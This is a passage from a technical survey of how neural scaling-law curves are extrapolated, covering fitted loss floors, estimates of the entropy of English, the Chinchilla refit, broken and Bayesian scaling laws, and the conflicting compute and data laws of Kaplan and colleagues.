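| 16×16 | 2,026 nats | 43 nats | 1.7 × 10^10 petaflop-days |
| 32×32 | 6,806 nats | 440 nats | 2.7 × 10^26 petaflop-days |

Training Chinchilla took about 7,000 petaflop-days. A developer could therefore test the 8×8 forecast over almost its full range, but the 32×32 forecast extends some 22 orders of magnitude beyond the compute of any such training run.

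For language, the loss curve had not departed from a power law. Henighan and colleagues used the pure power law fitted to GPT-3 and reported that they could not meaningfully estimate the entropy of natural language, even from the largest language models.

A caption's entropy also limits how much it can help a model predict a picture, because the information the two share cannot exceed that entropy. In the largest text-to-image models, the shared information was about 10% of the caption's information, and it grew with the logarithm of model size. A logarithm has no upper limit, so this trend must eventually exceed the bound if extrapolated far enough. Henighan and colleagues estimated that the share would reach 20% at about 3 trillion parameters. At the same rate, it would pass 100% at around 10^40 parameters, so the bound does not constrain any realistic forecast. The true limit is probably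 lower, because much of the text in their data had little to do with the picture.

### Progress after the loss curve flattens

Henighan and colleagues then tested whether a model stops improving in useful ways when its loss approaches the lowest possible value. They replaced the output layer of the models trained on 32×32 pictures with a classifier, then fine-tuned the whole network to classify ImageNet pictures of the same size. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the classification task alone.

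The loss for predicting pixels began to level off towards its floor at around 10 million parameters. The classification error of the pretrained models kept falling as a pure power law in model size, well past the point where the pixel loss had flattened. The networks without pretraining overfitted, so size alone did not produce the improvement.

The arithmetic makes the result less surprising. On the fitted curve, going from 10 million to 100 million parameters lowers the loss from 2.41 to 2.36 nats per colour value. This 2% drop looks flat on a graph, but the reducible loss falls by 26%, or about 170 nats per picture. Information about which of 1,000 categories a picture belongs to can lower the loss by at most ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats. A model could therefore go from having no information about the categories to identifying them perfectly while its loss per picture fell by only 0.1%.

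A forecaster who treated the flat pixel loss as the end of progress would have been too pessimistic about classification. However, the experiment covers only one task and very small pictures, and it does not show why the larger models did better. Henighan and colleagues suggest that the last few bits of loss contain important information about the pictures' content, but also that pretraining may simply protect large networks against overfitting.

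A similar gap between loss and usefulness exists in text. Majumdar points out that many programs can meet the same specification, with different variable names or formatting. The entropy of the tokens is then above zero, so no model can predict them exactly, but a model could still write a working program every time.

### Estimates of the entropy of English

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constant E in the Chinchilla formula at 1.69 nats per token and described it as the entropy of natural text. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier reached a similar figure by a different method. The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, so if E is right, 87% of that loss is irreducible. Researchers who later refitted the same data got a different value, but most people still quote 1.69.

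Most older estimates are in bits per character. Dividing 1.7 nats per token by ln 2 gives 2.45 bits per token, which is 0.57 bits per character if a token averages 4.3 characters.

The weak point is the 4.3. At 3 characters per token the result would be 0.82, and at 5 it would be 0.49. On the same 96 passages of web text, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* counted about 4.7 bytes per token for one family of open models, Pythia, and 4.9 for another, Delphi. (In plain English text, a byte is almost always one character.)

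Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) gave the classic independent estimate of the entropy of English. Shannon showed a person a passage, had them guess the next letter until they got it right, and recorded the number of guesses. An identical twin who guessed in the same order could reconstruct the passage from those numbers, so they contain all the information in the text. Their entropy is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the letters, and a related formula gives a lower bound. With 100 letters of context, Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

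Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced the guesses with bets in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978). The subject divided their capital among 27 possible next symbols and received 27 times the amount bet on the correct one. A gambler who spreads the money evenly neither gains nor loses, which gives an estimate of log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits per symbol. The faster the capital grows, the lower the estimate. Unlike guesses, bets show how confident the subject is, and a gambler who knows the true probabilities would arrive at the entropy itself.

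A language model can compress a text to about as many bits as its total loss on that text, which gives an upper bound on entropy without human subjects. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), Brown and colleagues used a model that predicts each word from the previous two. Modern language models predict from far more context. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) plotted a language model's total loss against text length and found a slope of 2.56 nats per token. Assuming 3 to 4 characters per token, the paper calls this consistent with the 1 bit per character it attributes to Shannon.

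| Source | Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | guessing letters | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King | betting on letters | about 1.3 |
| Brown and colleagues | three-word model | at most 1.75 |
| *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* | loss of a language model | 0.92 to 1.23 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | fitted constant E | about 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | loss achieved on recent web text | 0.48 |

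The last row is the 0.334 nats per byte mentioned earlier, converted to bits. It is lower than both Shannon's lower bound and Chinchilla's supposed floor, but it doesn't refute either, because the figures are for different texts. Shannon, like Cover and King, used only 26 letters and a space, while the web pages also contain capitals, digits and punctuation. The text alone can change a single model's loss. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, had a loss of 0.395 nats per byte on web pages collected in August 2026 and 0.479, or 21% more, on pages collected in 2019.

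Context length explains part of the gap between the human and machine figures. Shannon thought the entropy per letter levelled off after about 100 letters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) measured how well language models predict text from increasingly long contexts, and in many cases the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters. If text that far back does help prediction, an experiment with 100 letters of context overestimates the limit.

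The entropy rate of text is the entropy of the next token given all the earlier text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) notes that even an ideal predictor's loss approaches this rate only as the context grows without limit.

### Refuting a limit with an achieved loss

A claimed minimum loss is wrong if any model achieves a lower loss on the same text. This is the simplest test of such a claim, and it requires no theory of language.

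*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* assumed an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte for educational web text with at most 512 bytes of context, extrapolated from the losses of published models. The best result under these conditions was 0.638, from Kimi-K2-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assumed limit is 7% lower, so the result is consistent with it. A future model with a loss of 0.59 would refute the limit only if it also had no more than 512 bytes of context.

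On recent web text, the same test did rule out some values. The study's fit to smaller models gave a range of 0.260 to 0.352 nats per byte for the lowest possible loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already achieved a loss of 0.334, so the researchers excluded everything above that, about a fifth of the range. The best estimate, 0.317, did not change.

The test can only reject floors that are too high, so a claimed floor of zero would always pass. The bound also depends on which model the tester uses. DeepSeek's model had the lowest loss on the recent text, but its loss on the educational text with short context was 0.682, which would have given a looser bound than Kimi-K2-Base.

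The main risk is that a model has memorised the test passages and so achieves a loss below the limit, even though the limit is correct. The researchers chose pages from August 2026 to reduce this risk, but a recent page can still quote older text.

### Whether the entropy rate is above zero

A fitted floor would be misleading if the entropy of text had no lower limit except zero. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's data and suggested that the entropy per letter does not level off. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, gives the modern version of this idea. The total entropy H of a text of t tokens grows roughly as

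H(t) = h·t + A·t^β

where β is between 0 and 1 and h is the entropy rate. The derivative, h + βA·t^(β−1), is approximately the entropy of the next token after t tokens of context. It falls towards h as a power law.

Hilberg estimated β at 0.5 from Shannon's data for texts of up to 100 letters, and his original version set h to zero. Dębowski calls the evidence meagre. Compressing much larger collections of text gives a β of about 0.8, with little difference between languages. At that value, halving the excess over h takes 32 times as much context.

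With so slow a decline, measurements can hardly distinguish a zero entropy rate from a positive one. The table compares two invented sources that both have an entropy of 1 bit per character after 100 characters:

| Context in characters | h = 0, β = 0.8 | h = 0.3, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

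The 2025 measurements show a decline up to about 10,000 characters, and at that length the curves are only 0.03 bits apart. The difference becomes large only at contexts longer than most books.

A positive entropy rate is compatible with a power-law decline, as an artificial source called the Santa Fe process shows. Each token consists of a fact's number and whether that fact is true. The numbers are random, with some much more common than others, and a single coin toss fixes the truth of each fact for the whole text. A fact's truth value therefore adds one bit of entropy at its first mention and none afterward. New facts become rarer as the text grows, so their truth values' contribution to the entropy per token falls as a power law. The number of the next fact never becomes easier to predict, which keeps the entropy rate above zero.

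Dębowski derives neural scaling laws from Hilberg's hypothesis, but the derivation takes the entropy rate h as given, so it can't be used to estimate h. The predicted exponents also do not match measurements well. For a source like the Santa Fe process, a β of 0.8 implies scaling exponents of 0.20 for data and 0.25 for parameters, whereas Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 and 0.076.

The most direct attempt to settle the question is *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language* (2016) by Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski. They compressed 20 collections of text in six languages, the largest 7.8 gigabytes, and extrapolated the results to infinite length. They concluded that the entropy rate is positive and about 20% lower than estimates made without extrapolation. But this result depends on the shape of the curve they chose, as does any lower limit estimated by fitting a curve.

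Another reason to expect a positive entropy rate is that text contains phone numbers, lottery results and other details that no amount of earlier text would reveal. If such details keep appearing at a steady rate, the entropy rate cannot be zero. However, one random digit in every 10,000 characters adds only 0.0003 bits per character, so this argument does not support a floor near 0.57.

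## How precisely a limit can be estimated before it is reached

When developers fit the floor E together with the exponent, the two estimates depend on each other. A curve with a low floor and a small exponent can pass through almost the same points as one with a higher floor and a larger exponent.

### The trade-off between exponent and limit

Consider two curves, where x is training compute as a multiple of the smallest run:

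Curve A: L = 1.8 + 1.2·x^(−0.15)

Curve B: L = 1.5 + 1.5·x^(−0.1106)

| x | Loss on curve A | Loss on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 2.650 | 2.663 |
| 100 | 2.401 | 2.401 |
| 10^4 | 2.101 | 2.042 |
| 10^6 | 1.951 | 1.825 |
| 10^8 | 1.876 | 1.696 |

The two losses differ by less than 0.015 nats for every x between 1 and 100, but the curves separate beyond that range. Curve A reaches a loss of 1.9 when 1.2·x^(−0.15) has fallen to 0.1, at x = 12^(1/0.15), or about 1.6 × 10^7. Curve B reaches it when 1.5·x^(−0.1106) has fallen to 0.4, at about 1.6 × 10^5. A developer whose runs covered only the first two orders of magnitude could not tell which curve applies, so the compute needed for the target is uncertain by a factor of 100. Curve B reaches a loss of 1.7 at about 8 × 10^7, while curve A never reaches it.

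The slope of the curve explains the trade-off. Writing the exponent as a positive number c, the slope against ln x is

dL / d(ln x) = −c·(L − E)

The measured loss L and slope determine the product c·(L − E), but not either factor on its own. If a forecaster assumes a lower E, L − E is larger, and a smaller c gives the same slope. At x = 10, the product is 0.127 on curve A and 0.129 on curve B.

Only the curvature separates the two constants. The second derivative is c²·(L − E), and dividing it by the size of the slope gives c. At x = 10 the second derivative is 0.019 on curve A and 0.014 on curve B. To choose between the curves, a developer has to measure how fast the slope changes, which takes much more precise data than measuring the slope.

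Widening the range helps more than proportionally. Suppose curve A is correct and the runs extend from x = 1 to 10,000. A curve with a floor of 1.5 that matches it at both ends is up to 0.05 nats above it in between, almost four times the largest gap over the narrower range.

### How much fitted limits vary in practice

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran into this problem with a vision transformer, a type of image network. They pretrained it on subsets of a private Google collection of 300 million images and measured its error rate on ImageNet after giving it ten labelled images per category. They fitted M2, the power law plus a constant, to the results for up to 500 million examples seen. They tried five exponents between −0.24 and −0.40, fitting the other constants for each.

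All five curves overlapped closely on the data. The curve with an exponent of −0.24 fitted best, but the one with −0.40 gave the best predictions for 1 to 2 billion examples. Halving the reducible error takes 18 times as much data with the first exponent and less than 6 times as much with the second. But the steeper curve also levels off at a higher error, so the best-fitting curve predicted too little error for the larger runs, even though it understated how fast the reducible error was shrinking.

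The fitted floor, or irreducible loss, can also change with the sample of runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, which are settings, such as learning rate, that a developer picks before training. They fitted the Chinchilla form to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but their irreducible losses varied widely. The researchers conclude that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to level off.

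Poor tuning adds a bias to this noise. About 8% of the random settings brought a model with 4 million parameters within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28% for a model with 134 million. A short search therefore leaves small models further from their best than large ones. The extra loss in small models makes the curve look more bent than it is, which should raise the fitted floor. Lourie and colleagues could not recover a usable law with 4 or 16 settings per model size, and they needed 256 for an accurate one.

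### The Chinchilla refit

The best-known floor for text, Chinchilla's 1.69 nats per token, also changed when other researchers refitted the data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the training runs from a scatter plot in the original paper. They read each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the colour. The colour scale has only 256 shades, which limits the precision to about 0.01 nats, close to the largest gap between curves A and B for x up to 100. They fitted the same formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to 240 runs:

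| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The floor rose by about four standard errors, and the data exponent β rose with it, as expected from the trade-off between them. The two sets of constants give similar losses for Chinchilla, 1.92 and 1.97 nats, but the amount that further scaling could remove falls from 0.23 to 0.16 nats. A target of 1.80 nats is achievable under the original constants but lies below the new floor.

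The standard error of 0.03 doesn't account for the choice of which runs to include. Besiroglu and colleagues had dropped five of the 245 runs, which had very few training tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. When they put those runs back, E rose to 1.89, a change of more than twice the standard error.

They also criticised the original confidence intervals as implausibly narrow. These intervals were for the exponents that divide compute between model size and data, not for E. The best model size grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a. The refit gave an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would take about 600,000 runs, whereas the original study had somewhat more than 400.

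One of its lead authors traced the mistake to the optimiser, the program that searches for the best constants. The program minimised the average error per run instead of the total, which made the numbers so small that it stopped before finding the best fit. It also stopped early in each of the repeated fits behind the confidence intervals. The constants hardly moved from their starting values, so the fits agreed almost perfectly.

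*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later checked the result with 115 points decoded from a figure in the original paper. Its interval for *a* was about 0.045 wide, close to that of Besiroglu and colleagues. Its central estimate of about 0.50 supports the original advice to increase model size and training data at the same rate.

### Held-out runs and bootstrap intervals

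One remedy is to choose the floor by how well it predicts instead of how well it fits. A developer holds out the largest runs, fits the curve to the rest with several candidate floors, and keeps the floor that best predicts the held-out runs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues arrived at −0.40 this way. But because the held-out runs helped choose the floor, they can't independently test the final forecast, so testing it requires even larger runs.

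The held-out runs also need to be much larger than the runs used in the fit. If the fit covers x from 1 to 100, curves A and B differ by only 0.007 nats at x = 200 and by 0.027 nats at x = 1,000. Large runs are the most expensive, and leaving them out of the fit removes the points that constrain the floor most.

A developer can also reduce the noise in the smaller runs. Compute grows with the square of model size when parameters and data increase together, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. Lourie and colleagues estimate that the error from imperfect tuning shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of random settings tried and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. If γ is 4, sixteen times as many runs cut the error to a quarter. If γ is 1, as they found for their larger models, the same increase cuts it to 1/256. Errors at the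 ends of the range affect the forecast more than those near its centre, so they recommend more effort at the ends, though they have not yet tested this plan.

Researchers commonly use a bootstrap to estimate how uncertain a fitted constant is. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 240 runs at random from their 240, allowing repeats, and refitted the formula to the new set. They did this 4,000 times and calculated the standard error of E from the spread of its values.

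A bootstrap assumes that the formula is correct and measures only the variation due to the choice of runs. If the true curve has a different shape, every refit has the same error, and the interval can be narrow yet exclude the true value. The optimiser also has to finish its search on every refit, and the original Chinchilla intervals were wrong because it did not.

### Fixing the limit from outside knowledge

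A developer who knows the limit independently can hold it fixed and fit only the other constants, which removes the trade-off. This works well for artificial tasks in which the researchers set the noise.

With real text, the fixed value may be wrong, and the error may barely affect the fit. If curve A is true and the developer fixes the floor at 1.5, the fitted curve is still within 0.015 nats of every run up to x = 100. But the forecast of the compute needed for a loss of 1.9 is 100 times too low. If curve B is true and the developer fixes the floor at 1.8, that forecast is 100 times too high. The developer would also reject a target of 1.75 as impossible, although curve B reaches it at about x = 10^7.

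Fixing the floor also narrows the interval on the exponent, because the interval no longer includes uncertainty about the floor. A wrong floor therefore produces a wrong exponent with a small standard error. Setting only an upper bound on the floor, such as the lowest loss any model has achieved on the same text, is less risky because the fitted floor can still take any lower value.

In one comparison by Lourie and colleagues, the conclusion depended on how they treated the floor. They compared transformers that apply normalisation, which controls the size of internal signals, before each main step of the computation (pre-norm) with transformers that apply it after each step (post-norm). They fitted a law to each design at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked it at 134 million. Pre-norm was better over the range they tested. The extrapolated post-norm curve eventually overtook the pre-norm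 curve when each design had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both shared one.

They favoured pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune and partly because its advantage was clearest near the data, where the laws are most reliable. A shared floor makes sense if both designs could in principle learn the text perfectly, but it would hide a real difference if one could not.

### Curves that change slope

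All of these methods have trouble if the curve changes direction beyond the measured range. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for such changes, which they call breaks:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

The constant a is the limit, b·x^(−c₀) is the first power law, and the product ∏ has one factor for each break. Far below the scale dᵢ, the factor is close to 1. Far above dᵢ, it is close to (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), which adds cᵢ to the exponent. The constant fᵢ sets how gradual the break is, and small values make it sharp. A negative cᵢ can make the curve rise, as in double descent. With no breaks the formula is M2, and with c₀ = 0 it can start flat at the guessing level.

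This flexibility requires three extra constants per break. On the 72 image-classification curves collected by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, the broken law gave the best extrapolation in 69% of cases and M4, the S-shaped curve with both limits, in 14%. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the same formulas on these curves and found nearly equal average errors, 0.0406 for the broken law and 0.0415 for M4. Evidently the broken law wins more often but makes larger errors when it fails. In Caballero and colleagues' own results for one type of network on the Caltech101 dataset, even a pure power law beat the broken law on five of six curves.

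Caballero and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a break before it happens. They trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 examples and more than 1,000 repetitions at each size. The curve becomes much steeper after a break at about 415 examples. They could predict the rest of the curve accurately only if the fit included some runs with at least 720 examples.

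To find out how much of this was due to noise, they repeated the exercise with noiseless values computed from the fitted formula. They still needed points up to at least 415, almost at the break.

For a sharp break with f = 0.05 and c = 1, the factor in the formula at half the scale of the break is about 1 − 0.05 × 0.5^20, which differs from 1 by about one part in 20 million. No real experiment could detect that difference. For a gradual break with f = 1 and the same c, the factor at the same point is already 0.67.

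A possible break also makes a plateau ambiguous. Lee and colleagues point out that a plateau can mean either that the curve is near its limit or that a steep fall is still to come. If a fall is coming, a forecaster who takes the plateau for the floor will be too pessimistic.

### Bayesian extrapolation

A Bayesian forecast starts with a prior, a description of which curves are plausible before any measurement. It then gives more weight to the curves that match the data. The result is a range of predictions with probabilities instead of a single line. If several floors fit the data, they all contribute to this range.

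Lee and colleagues used a prior-data fitted network, a transformer that learns to make such forecasts from artificial examples. They trained it as follows:

1. They generated a random curve. Some curves fall throughout, some have one to three breaks while falling, and some fall, rise and fall again.
2. They built each falling segment from M3 or M4 with random constants, rescaled it to a random height, and added noise.
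3. They cut the curve at a random point and gave the network only the part before the cut.
4. They trained the network to assign high probability to the true values after the cut, using 1.6 million artificial curves in all.

Given measurements from a real scaling curve, the network returns a probability distribution for performance at each larger scale. It does not return a value for the floor, E, so uncertainty about the floor appears only as a wider spread in the predictions.

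The table gives the average root-mean-square error of the logarithm, where lower is better.

| Scaling curves | M4 | Broken law | Lee and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 image-classification curves | 0.0415 | 0.0406 | 0.0280 |
| 192 language-model curves (ColPret) | 0.0410 | 0.0998 | 0.0271 |
| 16 double-descent curves | 0.0910 | 0.0468 | 0.0335 |
| 5 language-modelling curves | 0.0009 | 0.0016 | 0.0013 |
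| 5 translation curves | 0.0208 | 0.0184 | 0.0248 |

The network does best on irregular curves. M4 is more accurate on simple ones, such as the five language-modelling curves, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the complicated shapes in the prior interfere with the network's predictions there.

The prior also assumes that a steadily falling curve will not change slope after the cut. For such curves, Lee and colleagues placed the cut only in the last segment, so the training data included no examples of such a change. They did this deliberately, because almost anything could happen after an unexpected break, and allowing for one would make the intervals too wide to be useful. The intervals are therefore valid only if no new break occurs. On one double-descent curve, the network was given only the first fall and did not predict the rise that followed.

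### An upper limit for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Researchers often track its progress by the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct. Here the limit is a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the pass rate R with a sigmoid:

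R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Rearranging gives (A − R)/(R − R₀) = (C_mid/C)^B, which is M4 with α = 1, written for a rising pass rate instead of a falling error. Khatri and colleagues chose this curve because it gave more stable fits than a power law.

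Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. In the longest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours, using a training recipe they call ScaleRL. They fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out roughly the first 1,500, and extended it to the end of the run. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and extended the curve to 45,000. The later measurements closely followed the curve in both runs.

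These tests extend the curve by a factor of two to three in compute, so they test the next stretch of the curve more than they test A itself. Khatri and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of A by repeating the ScaleRL run three times, which gave a margin of ±0.02. The successful forecasts also involved stable recipes, and some of the alternatives the team tried became unstable in longer runs.

The fitted ceiling, A, depends on the training recipe as well as the problems. In an early version of the recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, so a forecaster who took 0.52 for the limit of the task would have been too pessimistic. Allowing longer answers also raised A, although it slowed early progress. The larger model passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

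Khatri and colleagues compared the efficiency of similar recipes by averaging the ceiling, A, across the runs, fixing it at that value, and refitting only the other parameters. This makes the efficiency parameter, B, easier to compare, but any real difference in the ceilings then shows up as a difference in B.

Other researchers fit curves without a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the sigmoid with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, R = R₀ + k·log(C/C_ref), where k and C_ref are constants. Both curves fitted the measurements with an average R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Forecasts were reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. The sigmoid's plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most RL budgets.

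The two curves are similar before then. Suppose the pass rate starts at 0.2, the ceiling is 0.6 and B is 1. At twice C_mid, the sigmoid gives 0.467, and a straight line in log compute that matches its height and slope at C_mid gives 0.469. The difference is far smaller than the ±0.02 margin on A. At ten times C_mid, the sigmoid gives 0.56, while the line gives 0.63, which is already above the ceiling. The line reaches a pass rate of 100% at about 400 times C_mid.

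## Checking one scaling law against another

A developer can find a fault in an extrapolation without knowing the theoretical bound. If two scaling laws for the same kind of model give incompatible predictions for the same training run, at least one of them must fail by that scale. Kaplan and colleagues found such a conflict between their own laws for compute and data.

### Where the compute law passes the data law

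Their compute law gives the loss that a developer can reach with C petaflop-days, if the model has the best size for that budget and reads each token only once:

L(C) = (3.1×10^8 / C)^0.050

Their data law gives the loss of a large model on a fixed set of D tokens. It can read these tokens many times, and training stops when the loss on test text no longer falls:

L(D) = (5.4×10^13 / D)^0.095

Training on D tokens once should not give a lower test loss than training on them repeatedly and stopping when that loss is lowest. L(D) is therefore a lower limit on the loss of any run with D tokens. This limit is empirical. Kaplan and colleagues measured it with one model of about 700 million parameters and did not tune the settings that restrain memorisation, so better settings could lower it.

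To compare the two laws, we need to know how many tokens a run uses at each budget. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, which leaves

D = 2×10^10 · C^0.27

Ten times the compute therefore goes with only 1.9 times as many tokens. Substituting this D into the data law gives a loss that falls as C^(−0.095 × 0.27), or C^(−0.026). The compute law falls almost twice as steeply, as C^(−0.050). Both are straight lines on log-log axes, so they must cross:

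| Compute (petaflop-days) | Tokens used | Loss predicted from compute | Lowest loss allowed by the data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 6.9 × 10^10 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10^4 | 2.4 × 10^11 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 10^6 | 8.3 × 10^11 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| 10^8 | 2.9 × 10^12 | 1.06 | 1.32 |

Setting the two laws equal gives ln C = 0.227 / 0.02435 = 9.32. The laws cross at about 1.1 × 10^4 petaflop-days and 1.67 nats per token. With more compute than that, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the number of training tokens allows.

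The same paper also gives a second estimate of the data used, D = 4×10^10 · C^0.26, which moves the crossing to about 1.1 × 10^5 petaflop-days and 1.49 nats. Doubling the number of tokens lowers the loss predicted by the data law by only 6%, but the two lines have such similar slopes that this alone raises the compute at the crossing by a factor of 2^(0.095/0.02435), or about 15. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at roughly 10^4 petaflop-days and 1.7 nats, and warned that the numbers could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction.

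The conflict also appears in the paper's rule for avoiding overfitting, which requires at least 5,000 · N^0.74 tokens for a model with N parameters. At 10^4 petaflop-days, the best model has about a trillion parameters. The rule requires 4 trillion tokens for a model that size, but the compute-efficient run uses only 0.24 trillion. A model could therefore overfit even if none of its training data is repeated.

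### The conjecture about the entropy of language

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their laws must break down at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that if models larger than a trillion parameters need data on a quite different scale, a model of that size may have already extracted all the reliable information in text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy per token.

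The calculation gives little support for this. Neither law contains a floor, and any two straight lines with different slopes cross somewhere, so these would cross whether the entropy of text was 1.7 nats or zero. The loss at the crossing is also close to Chinchilla's fitted floor of 1.69 only with the first estimate of D, since the second gives 1.49.

Later models had to operate close to this supposed limit. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop-days, and its fitted curve gives a loss of about 1.73 nats per token at that compute. Henighan and colleagues still could not see enough of a bend in the loss curve to estimate the entropy of language. Kaplan and colleagues counted 4.3 characters per token in their data, so 1.7 nats per token is 0.40 nats per character. DeepSeek's model has since reached 0.334 nats per byte, though on different text.

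A forecaster who interpreted the crossing as the end of progress would have expected gains to stop within an order of magnitude of GPT-3's training compute. Ignoring the crossing and keeping to the recommended division of compute would have made the forecast too optimistic, because that division provided too few training tokens to reach the predicted loss.

### The same conflict in images

Henighan and colleagues repeated the check on images of 8×8 and 16×16 pixels. For the larger size, the best model had about 2.8×10^8 · C^0.74 parameters, so the number of tokens grew as C^0.26, much as it did for language. When they extended the compute and data curves, the compute curve again passed below the data curve.

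This version of the check used the reducible loss, so adding a floor to each law does not remove the conflict. However, the researchers subtracted each curve's own floor, and the floors of the two fits for 16×16 images differ by 10 nats. That difference is as large as the entire reducible loss the compute curve predicts at about 10^4 petaflop-days, so at that scale or beyond, the position of a crossing depends heavily on how they treated the floors.

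They also changed the exponent for model size by 5% in each direction and found the projections extremely sensitive to it. The exponents for model size and data add up to 1, so a 5% change in the first, from 0.74, moves the second from 0.26 to 0.22 or 0.30, a change of about 14%. The same test on the language laws, with the number of tokens at 1 petaflop-day held fixed, moves the crossing from 1.1 × 10^4 petaflop-days to 3,500, where the loss is 1.77 nats, or to 53,000, where it is 1.54.

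Henighan and colleagues suggested a hypothesis that could resolve the conflict, though they had not tested it. In their plots, the loss during training came closer to the data curve as models grew, so larger models learned more from a single pass through the data. If this continued, one pass would eventually be enough to reach the data limit. The compute curve would then bend and follow the data curve, and the best division between model size and data might change.

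### How the division of compute changed

Two years after Kaplan and colleagues, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* found that the division was already wrong at scales that developers could test. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division in three ways:

1. They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.
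2. They fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, varied the model size within each, and located the lowest loss with a parabola.
3. They fitted the Chinchilla form to all the final losses and calculated the best division from the formula.

| Estimate | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Lowest training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
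| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Chinchilla form | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Under the old rule, ten times the compute called for a model about 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Under the new one, both grow by a factor of about 3.2. DeepMind tested the new rule by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

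Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier result partly on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens for all models and used losses from partway through to estimate the results of shorter runs. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so training on less data looked worse than it was. Most of the earlier models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters, and the best model size does not follow an exact power law over the whole range.

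Barkeshli and colleagues found that a difference in how parameters are counted can reproduce most of the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which form the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table holds most of a very small model's parameters but few of a large one's, so leaving it out makes model size seem to grow much faster. For example, with GPT-2's vocabulary, widening a two-layer model from 64 to 2,048 multiplies its total parameters by about 60, but its non-embedding parameters by 1,024.

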